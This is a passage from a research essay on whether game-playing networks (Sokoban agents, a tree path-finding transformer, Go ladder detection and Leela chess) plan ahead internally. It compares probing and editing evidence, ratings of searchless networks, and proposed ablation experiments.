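The same project also shows that researchers can easily miss a comparison between plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and choose the most valuable one. They had looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The later study found competing routes by examining the weights. So if researchers used probes and patching on Leela and didn't find it comparing lines, that would be weak evidence that it doesn't.

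The competition between routes in Sokoban is much simpler than a search that scores each route, though. The researchers started the agent with two unfinished routes in its internal state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the agent chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The agent usually prefers short routes because they connect to the target first, not because it compares their lengths. Leela's response to two good lines could also come from a competition like this, without any estimate of how each line ends.

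Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the agent an optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because they think the path activations also act as a rough measure of a route's value. This is debatable, because the same activations represent both the route and its value, so the agent doesn't seem to have a separate objective that someone could replace.

They also examined earlier versions of the agent, which bears on p.b.'s expectation that a network learning to search should pass through a turning point in training. Their index of competition between directions jumps from −1 to +1 by about 19 million training steps, out of 2 billion. However, the index is

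(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and "cross" is the average weight to other directions. Whenever the two have opposite signs, the index is exactly −1 or +1, however small the weights are. The jump therefore shows that the signs changed early, not that a finished mechanism appeared suddenly. The weights continued to grow long afterwards.

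The researchers found the main components in four more agents of the same design. They still cannot explain how the agent decides to switch from one box to another, and 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning.

### Sokoban in a single pass

This kind of planning might require recurrence, in which case the Sokoban results would be weak evidence about Leela. So both teams also studied networks that, like Leela, pass each position once through a fixed series of layers and keep no memory of earlier turns.

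The single-pass network that Bush and colleagues trained has 24 blocks of layers. Their probes for box pushes become more accurate until about block 10, and their probes for the agent's path until about block 16. The network thus seems to finish computing the boxes' routes before the agent's. A complete plan appears by block 10 in two of the four levels they show in detail, but not in the other two.

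Editing worked here too, after the researchers multiplied the probe's vectors by 4. It worked best in the first block, although the probes were more accurate in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough plan in the first block and then refines it. Another possibility is that such a large change in the first block alters how later blocks represent the board. For instance, they might represent the short route as blocked, and the network would then plan normally around an obstacle that isn't there.

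Taufeeque and colleagues trained a smaller network of nine blocks. A probe that reads all its layers together predicts box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%, compared with 63.9% for the best single layer, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. The researchers did not report editing this plan. The network solved 97.9% of ordinary levels, nearly as many as the recurrent agent's 99.3%, but only 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with the agent's 76.6%. It had more than twice as many parameters as the recurrent agent, so size does not explain its weaker results.

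Having an opponent may matter more than recurrence. Bush and colleagues also trained a recurrent agent on a small version of Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player. They found little sign of the long-range path representation they had found in Sokoban. They could read a version limited to the next 16 steps, and the agent seemed to revise large parts of its plan more often. These results are preliminary and include no edits, but chess resembles this game more than Sokoban in one important way, because an opponent can upset any plan.

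### A transformer that finds paths in trees

The most fully explained case is also the simplest. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a goal. The input lists the tree's connections in random order. The transformer has six layers, each with one attention head, and 1.2 million parameters in total. After training on 150,000 trees, it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

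Suppose the root A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and the goal is E. Choosing between B and C at A requires looking further down the tree. Each node has only one parent, so there is only one path back from E. The transformer therefore works backwards from E to B and from B to A, which identifies B as the first step. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining and support this explanation with causal experiments.

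With six layers, the transformer can trace back at most five connections from the goal. On longer paths, it also works backwards from other nodes at the same time and uses the resulting pieces to find the next step. This is the kind of parallel processing that was only suspected in Leela.

Working backwards is much harder in chess. A rook can mate on h4 after many different earlier moves, and the opponent chooses half of them. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task in a single-layer transformer. But unlike Leela within one pass, that transformer outputs each step and reads it back before computing the next, so its depth doesn't limit the length of the path.

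### Ladders in Go

The work most similar to the chess case is a study of Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine that also combines a network with a search. A ladder in Go is a forced sequence in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones and the other extends it to escape. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the group dies, or meet a friendly stone that saves it. One stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide whether the first move is good. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a Go forum discussion, xela notes that following a ladder to its end can take about 60 moves, and distinguishes this from what the policy network may recognise immediately.

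*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Haoxing Du, 2023) examined a Go network with a technique similar to the logit lens. Du found channels that keep a stable meaning through the layers, and traced the network's judgement of ladders to a very small subset of its components. Interventions showed that these components cause the judgement.

However, a network can judge whether a ladder works without representing any of its moves. The zigzag always follows the same diagonal, so the network may only need to detect whether a suitable stone lies near that diagonal. Such a detector would depend on a distant point for the right reason and would correctly judge the outcome of a 60-move sequence. This is the clearest example of p.b.'s objection to the chess experiments.

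Unusual positions, such as ladders with odd shapes or several interfering stones, might reveal whether the network follows the sequence of moves or checks the diagonal. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* mentions an attack that makes another Go engine, KataGo, misjudge how close a large circular group is to capture, and adds that the attack partly works on Leela Zero.

### The cases on four tests

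The table compares the cases on whether researchers can read future moves from the network, whether those moves influence its choice, whether editing a plan makes the network follow the new one, and how much of the algorithm they can describe.

| Network | Future moves decodable | Future moves causally used | Plan editable | Algorithm described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, recurrent | Yes, about 50 steps ahead | Yes | Yes | Mostly, down to the weights |
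| Sokoban, single pass | Yes | Probably | Yes, in one preliminary study | In outline |
| Paths in trees | Yes | Yes | Not established | Yes, for a simple task |
| Ladders in Go | Not established | Only the judgement of the ladder | Not established | Responsible components located |
| Chess, Leela | Yes, best for the 3rd move | Their squares matter, but the reason is disputed | Not established | A few attention heads |

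The evidence for planning in chess is stronger than in the Go study because researchers can decode particular moves. It is weaker than in Sokoban, mainly because nobody has shown that those decoded moves can be edited. When Jenner and colleagues patched a square, they replaced all of its activations at once. The Sokoban edits change the represented direction more selectively, and the agent then takes a route it would otherwise have rejected.

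A similar experiment in chess could use Cruz's positions with two good lines. Researchers would weaken the probe's representation of the follow-up in the line Leela prefers, strengthen the follow-up in the other line, and leave the squares of both first moves alone. If Leela then switched to the other first move, and random changes of the same size rarely had this effect, the represented follow-up would probably be guiding its choice. A pattern network might also pass this test if it stored each pattern in terms of its follow-up. To rule that out, researchers would have to trace how Leela computes the follow-up from the board, as they have done for routes in Sokoban.

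## How strong play without search is, and how much of it look-ahead explains

If researchers could change Leela's move by editing a planned line inside the network, they would show that look-ahead guides some of its choices, but not how much weaker Leela would be without it. That depends on how strong the network is, how often games reach positions where look-ahead matters, and how much playing them badly hurts its results. Several teams have measured the network's strength, though their ratings differ by hundreds of points, and there is very little evidence on the other two factors.

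### A transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search-based chess engine's skill a network can learn by imitation. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate about 530 million positions from them. Stockfish also spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in those positions, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after each move. They trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters on these estimates.

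Smaller experiments compared this training target, the value of each move, with two others. A network trained to predict move values solved 83.3% of a puzzle set, compared with 77.5% for one trained to predict the value of positions and 65.7% for one trained to predict Stockfish's best move. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since a position typically has about 30 legal moves and so provides about 30 training examples for the network that predicts move values.

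The 270-million-parameter network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but 2299 against bots. It got every move right in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data.

The games involved some search. When the network gave each of its five best moves a winning chance above 99%, the program ran Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation agreed, played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. Without this step, the network sometimes switched between different ways of winning and failed to win. Stockfish chose moves only in positions that were already won, so it can't explain how the network reached them, but it probably raised the ratings somewhat.

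Ruoss and colleagues' network plays well in positions it has never seen. They conclude from this that it learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation, but flexible patterns would also work in many new positions. Their experiment with network depth is also ambiguous, because more layers leave room for both more steps of calculation and more refined patterns. With the number of parameters held fixed, puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The results are noisy too, since a network with two layers (54.7%) did better than one with four (40.5%).

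### One pass, or one pass for every move

People use "searchless" for two different ways of choosing a move. In policy-only play, the network runs once and the program plays the move with the highest probability. In value-based play, the program tries every legal move, runs the network on each resulting position, and picks the move with the best evaluation. Value-based play explicitly looks one move ahead, and it needs 20 to 30 forward passes instead of one.

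The networks from Ruoss and colleagues fall in between. They run once for each legal move, with the move as part of the input, but are never given the resulting position. The program therefore compares the moves, but the network has to compute what each one leads to.

Leela Chess Zero responded within weeks with *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024). The developers tested their value networks without search on 1,000 Lichess puzzles and took the other team's accuracy from that team's paper. With 1,000 puzzles and accuracy near 95%, chance alone can shift a result by more than a percentage point. Puzzle accuracy is also poor evidence of how well a network plays whole games.

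Later in 2024, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, presented a transformer designed around the geometry of the board. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that networks of this design outperform theirs at a similar size and with less computation.

Monroe and colleagues have since compared the networks in a tournament with 200 games between each pair. They anchored the ratings by setting the 270-million-parameter network at its earlier rating of 2299. Their own network, Leela-CF, has 191 million parameters and appears to be the same as BT4.

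| Network | How it chooses | Rating | Puzzles solved | Billion operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF | Policy only | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF | Value of resulting positions | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million | Predicted value of moves | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million | Predicted value of moves | 2044 | 86.2% | 14.2 |
| Older convolutional Leela network | Policy only | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
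| Older convolutional Leela network | Value of resulting positions | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 40 points. Leela-CF's policy is probably stronger than the 270-million-parameter network, although it uses less than a fiftieth of the computation. Explicitly looking one move ahead adds about 90 points to Leela-CF's rating and about 70 to the convolutional network's.

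### Why ratings of the same network disagree

A rating describes results against a particular pool of opponents. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% of the points. The formula applies within a pool, and a rating of 2300 in one pool can describe the same strength as 2600 in another.

Jenner and colleagues report that T82's policy reaches a rating of more than 2600 on Lichess. The same policy had much lower ratings in other measurements, where it always played its top move except in some openings.

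| Measured by | Opponents | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | Other engines and networks in a tournament | 2292 |
| Ruoss and colleagues | Lichess bots, blitz | 2224 |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Mostly policies from T82's own earlier layers | 2268 |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Lichess bots, bullet | 2306 |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Lichess bots, blitz | 2099 |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Lichess bots, rapid | 2237 |

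Ruoss and colleagues almost certainly tested the same transformer, although they describe T82 as convolutional. The dimensions match, and both teams found that their network solves 88.6% of the same 10,000 puzzles.

Different opponents could explain all of the gap between these ratings and 2600. The 270-million-parameter network is rated almost 600 points higher against people than against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win. Few people on Lichess play bots, so ratings in the two groups may not be comparable. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. If the bot that passed 2600 played mostly people, a difference of 300 to 500 points would not be surprising.

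T82's rating falls from bullet to blitz but rises again in rapid. Extra time helps only its opponents, because T82 makes the same single pass at every time control. That would explain the fall but not the rise, so differences between the player pools probably matter too.

Randomness in move choice can have a larger effect. Two programs that always play their top move repeat the same game from the same position, so testers need a source of variety. On Lichess, Sandmann and colleagues drew each bot's first five moves at random according to the network's probabilities. Ruoss and colleagues also drew five moves at random, but weighted the draws so heavily towards the top move that the network rarely played anything else. This may be one reason for their network's higher blitz rating.

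When Sandmann and colleagues drew every move of a tournament game this way, T82's rating fell from 2268 to 1367. A small probability of a bad move is harmless if the program always plays the top move, but the risk adds up over a game if it picks moves at random. If the policy gave losing moves a total of 5% in every position, the chance of avoiding them for 40 moves would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

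The label "grandmaster-level" needs some caution. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid it because it rests on online blitz games and engine tournaments, and online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings. They add that nobody has evaluated these networks at the slow time controls used in serious human tournaments.

### What explicit search adds

Ruoss and colleagues entered three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela in their tournament, so we can see what search adds to a given network. The versions with search used 400 simulations per move.

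| Engine | How it chooses | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value of resulting positions | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value of resulting positions | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Search | 2858 | 99.6% |

Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. By the standard Elo formula, Leela with search would score about 96% against its own policy without search. Against bots on Lichess, Leela gained only 396 points from search, which again shows how much a rating difference depends on the pool of opponents.

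Search also makes up for part of a network's weakness. In policy-only play, Leela-CF is 278 points stronger than the older convolutional network. When Monroe and colleagues put both networks into the full engine and played 2,000 games at each of three time controls, its advantage was only 105 to 112 points. The two tests used different opponents and openings, but the drop is large enough to suggest that search finds much of what the weaker network misses.

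Leela's policy rating already includes the benefit of any look-ahead inside the forward pass, so the 566 points don't separate the value of looking ahead from that of pattern recognition. The search may also rediscover tactics that the forward pass had already found, in which case the contributions of internal and explicit look-ahead overlap.

### Why the puzzle results do not give a share

Only 2.5% of 900,000 Lichess puzzles passed Jenner and colleagues' filter, but this doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead. The filter removed some puzzles as too easy, and Leela may look ahead in those too. It also removed puzzles that Leela gets wrong, although Sandmann and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in thousands of them.

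The 2.5% could also be too high. Passing the filter does not prove that Leela looks ahead in a puzzle, and in some puzzles that passed, the interventions had almost no effect. All 900,000 positions are also puzzles with a single winning move. In a normal game, several moves are often about equally good, and there are long stretches with no tactic available.

One also cannot convert the share of puzzles with large effects into rating points, because an intervention can sharply lower the log-odds of the correct move and still leave it ranked first. Even when the move changes, the rating loss depends on how often such positions occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Leela plays an equally strong opponent and that missing a decisive tactic lowers its score in that game by 0.4 on average. If the intervention causes one such miss in every ten games, Leela's expected score falls from 0.50 to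 0.46, a loss of about 28 rating points. If it causes one in every two games, the score falls to 0.30, a loss of about 147 rating points, even though the puzzle results could be identical in both cases.

### Solving puzzles and winning games

Jenner considers it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. Comparisons between networks give this some support, because networks with similar puzzle accuracy can differ in playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues found that Leela's policy and their 9-million-parameter transformer solved almost the same share of puzzles, 88.6% and 88.9%. But Leela's rating in their tournament was 267 points higher, enough for an expected score of about 82% against the transformer. Leela must have an advantage that this puzzle set does not measure, perhaps better judgement in quiet positions.

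Miłosz and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they trained BT4 further on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80% on 100,000 puzzles not used in this training, and from 60.0% to 68.0% on a set of very difficult puzzles. But its rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

They attribute the loss to training on positions unlike those the network reaches in its own games. Every puzzle contains a winning move, so a network trained only on puzzles may learn to expect one everywhere and play unsound attacks in quiet positions. Puzzle scores are also a limited measure in Sandmann and colleagues' steering experiment, where weakening Leela's preference for safe moves helped it solve more puzzles. That preference may well help Leela win games, a benefit that puzzle scores would not measure.

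Miłosz and colleagues also trained copies of BT4 by having them play games without search and rewarding good results. Most versions had an extra term in the training loss to stop the network from settling on a single line of play. One version penalised the network for dropping moves that the original rated as promising, and another rewarded it for spreading probability over all legal moves.

| Version of BT4 | All puzzles | Mates in four | Change in rating |
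|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.85% | 77.2% | |
| Keeps the original's promising moves | 94.87% | 81.4% | +12 ± 8 |
| Spreads probability over all moves | 94.90% | 81.6% | −6 ± 8 |
| Trained on puzzle solutions | 96.80% | | −258 ± 9 |

An improvement of four percentage points on mates in four therefore made very little difference over whole games, perhaps partly because most games aren't decided by a long forced mate.

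These experiments also give a rough idea of how much forgotten puzzles might weaken the network's play. Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that training on game results restores winning moves that the last layer had suppressed. In 71% of the puzzle positions that BT4 got wrong, the winning move ranked second, so the network often needed only a small correction. Out of 100,000 puzzles, the version that kept the original's promising moves solved 1,405 that the original had missed and missed 383 that the original had solved. Even if all 1,405 were forgotten puzzles, recovering them came with a gain of only about 12 rating points.

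However, these results do not show that tactical skill is unimportant. BT4 already solves nearly 94% of the puzzles, so it has little left to gain, but it might play far worse if it lost this skill. Showing how much of its strength depends on the mechanism behind the skill would require removing that mechanism, not just adding a little tactical accuracy.

### The lack of evidence from ordinary positions

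The main methods for detecting look-ahead need a known line and a single correct first move. In a quiet middlegame position, the opponent may have five reasonable replies, each with a different follow-up, and three first moves may be equally good. If an intervention makes Leela switch from one good move to another, it isn't clear that anything went wrong.

Finding no effect would also be hard to interpret, because Leela might not be looking ahead, or it might be considering several continuations, with the information spread over many squares. The evidence from ordinary positions is limited partly because the methods don't suit such positions.

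Lin and colleagues' feature method is more flexible, since the experimenter doesn't have to choose squares in advance. They trained it on positions from ordinary rated games, about 12.5 million of them. But they traced tactical reasoning only in individual examples. On random positions, they measured how separately BT4 processes its candidate moves, not how often it represents future ones.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) is a more systematic study that includes quiet moves. Litman used Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes the desired playing strength as an input. He removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 strength settings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much each removal changed the logit of a chosen move. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by the size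 of the change.

As the strength setting rose, this average moved to deeper layers for every type of move Litman measured. It moved 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once. The average also moved deeper for quiet moves and blunders, though by less. Stronger play thus seems to rely more on later layers in general, not only for tactics.

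If the shift occurred because stronger settings follow lines further, it should be larger for longer mates. Litman found no such pattern. Compared with the best other move in the same position, the additional shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. It was close to zero for sacrifices, which make up most of the evidence for look-ahead in Leela. This is slight evidence against longer look-ahead as the source of greater skill, but the depth of a computation only loosely indicates how far ahead the network looks. Also, Maia-3 learned from human moves, whereas Leela learned from search.

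### An experiment that would measure the contribution

A direct test would disable the pathways that seem to carry look-ahead and let the damaged network play full games. The obvious targets are L12H12 and the heads that do similar work, L12H17 and L13H3. The experimenter would have to disable all three heads together, since one can partly take over from another. Their outputs should be replaced with averages over many positions rather than zeros.

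Disabling whole heads would also remove whatever else they do. A more selective version would run the full engine on every position of the game to find the best line, then cut only the connections between the squares of that line. This would be closer to the puzzle experiments, but it would work poorly in positions without a clear best line, which are probably the majority.

Any damage to a network is likely to lower its rating, so the result needs a comparison with random damage of similar size. The experimenter could disable randomly chosen heads in the same layers, selected so that they change the activations by the same amount on average. Matching the controls by how many good moves they stop finding would make the comparison uninformative, since networks that miss equally good moves equally often should have similar ratings whichever heads are disabled.

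All versions should play their top move from a few hundred different openings, once with each colour. If about a third of the games are drawn, as in many of the matches that Miłosz and colleagues played, it takes roughly 800 games to distinguish a loss of 20 points from no loss. Comparing the targeted damage with one random control at the same precision takes about 1,600 games for each of the two. A single pass per move takes little compute, so a test of this size is feasible.

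If the targeted version lost 150 points and the random controls lost 30, the pathways would contribute about 120 points to the intact network's strength. That number would not be a fixed share of the total. Other heads might compensate for the loss, making the pathways look less important than they are, and a network that loses 100 points when either of two mechanisms is removed might lose 500 when both are. The result would also not show whether the pathways carry look-ahead or the kind of multi-move patterns that p.b. describes.

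Besides giving a rating, the games would include positions in which the damaged network chose a different move from the intact one, and a strong engine could estimate how much worse each of those moves was. Sorting these estimates by type of position would show whether the losses come from a few missed tactics or from many slightly worse moves in quiet play. If much of the loss came from quiet positions, that would support Jenner's guess that some look-ahead is always going on, although the heads might have other uses there.
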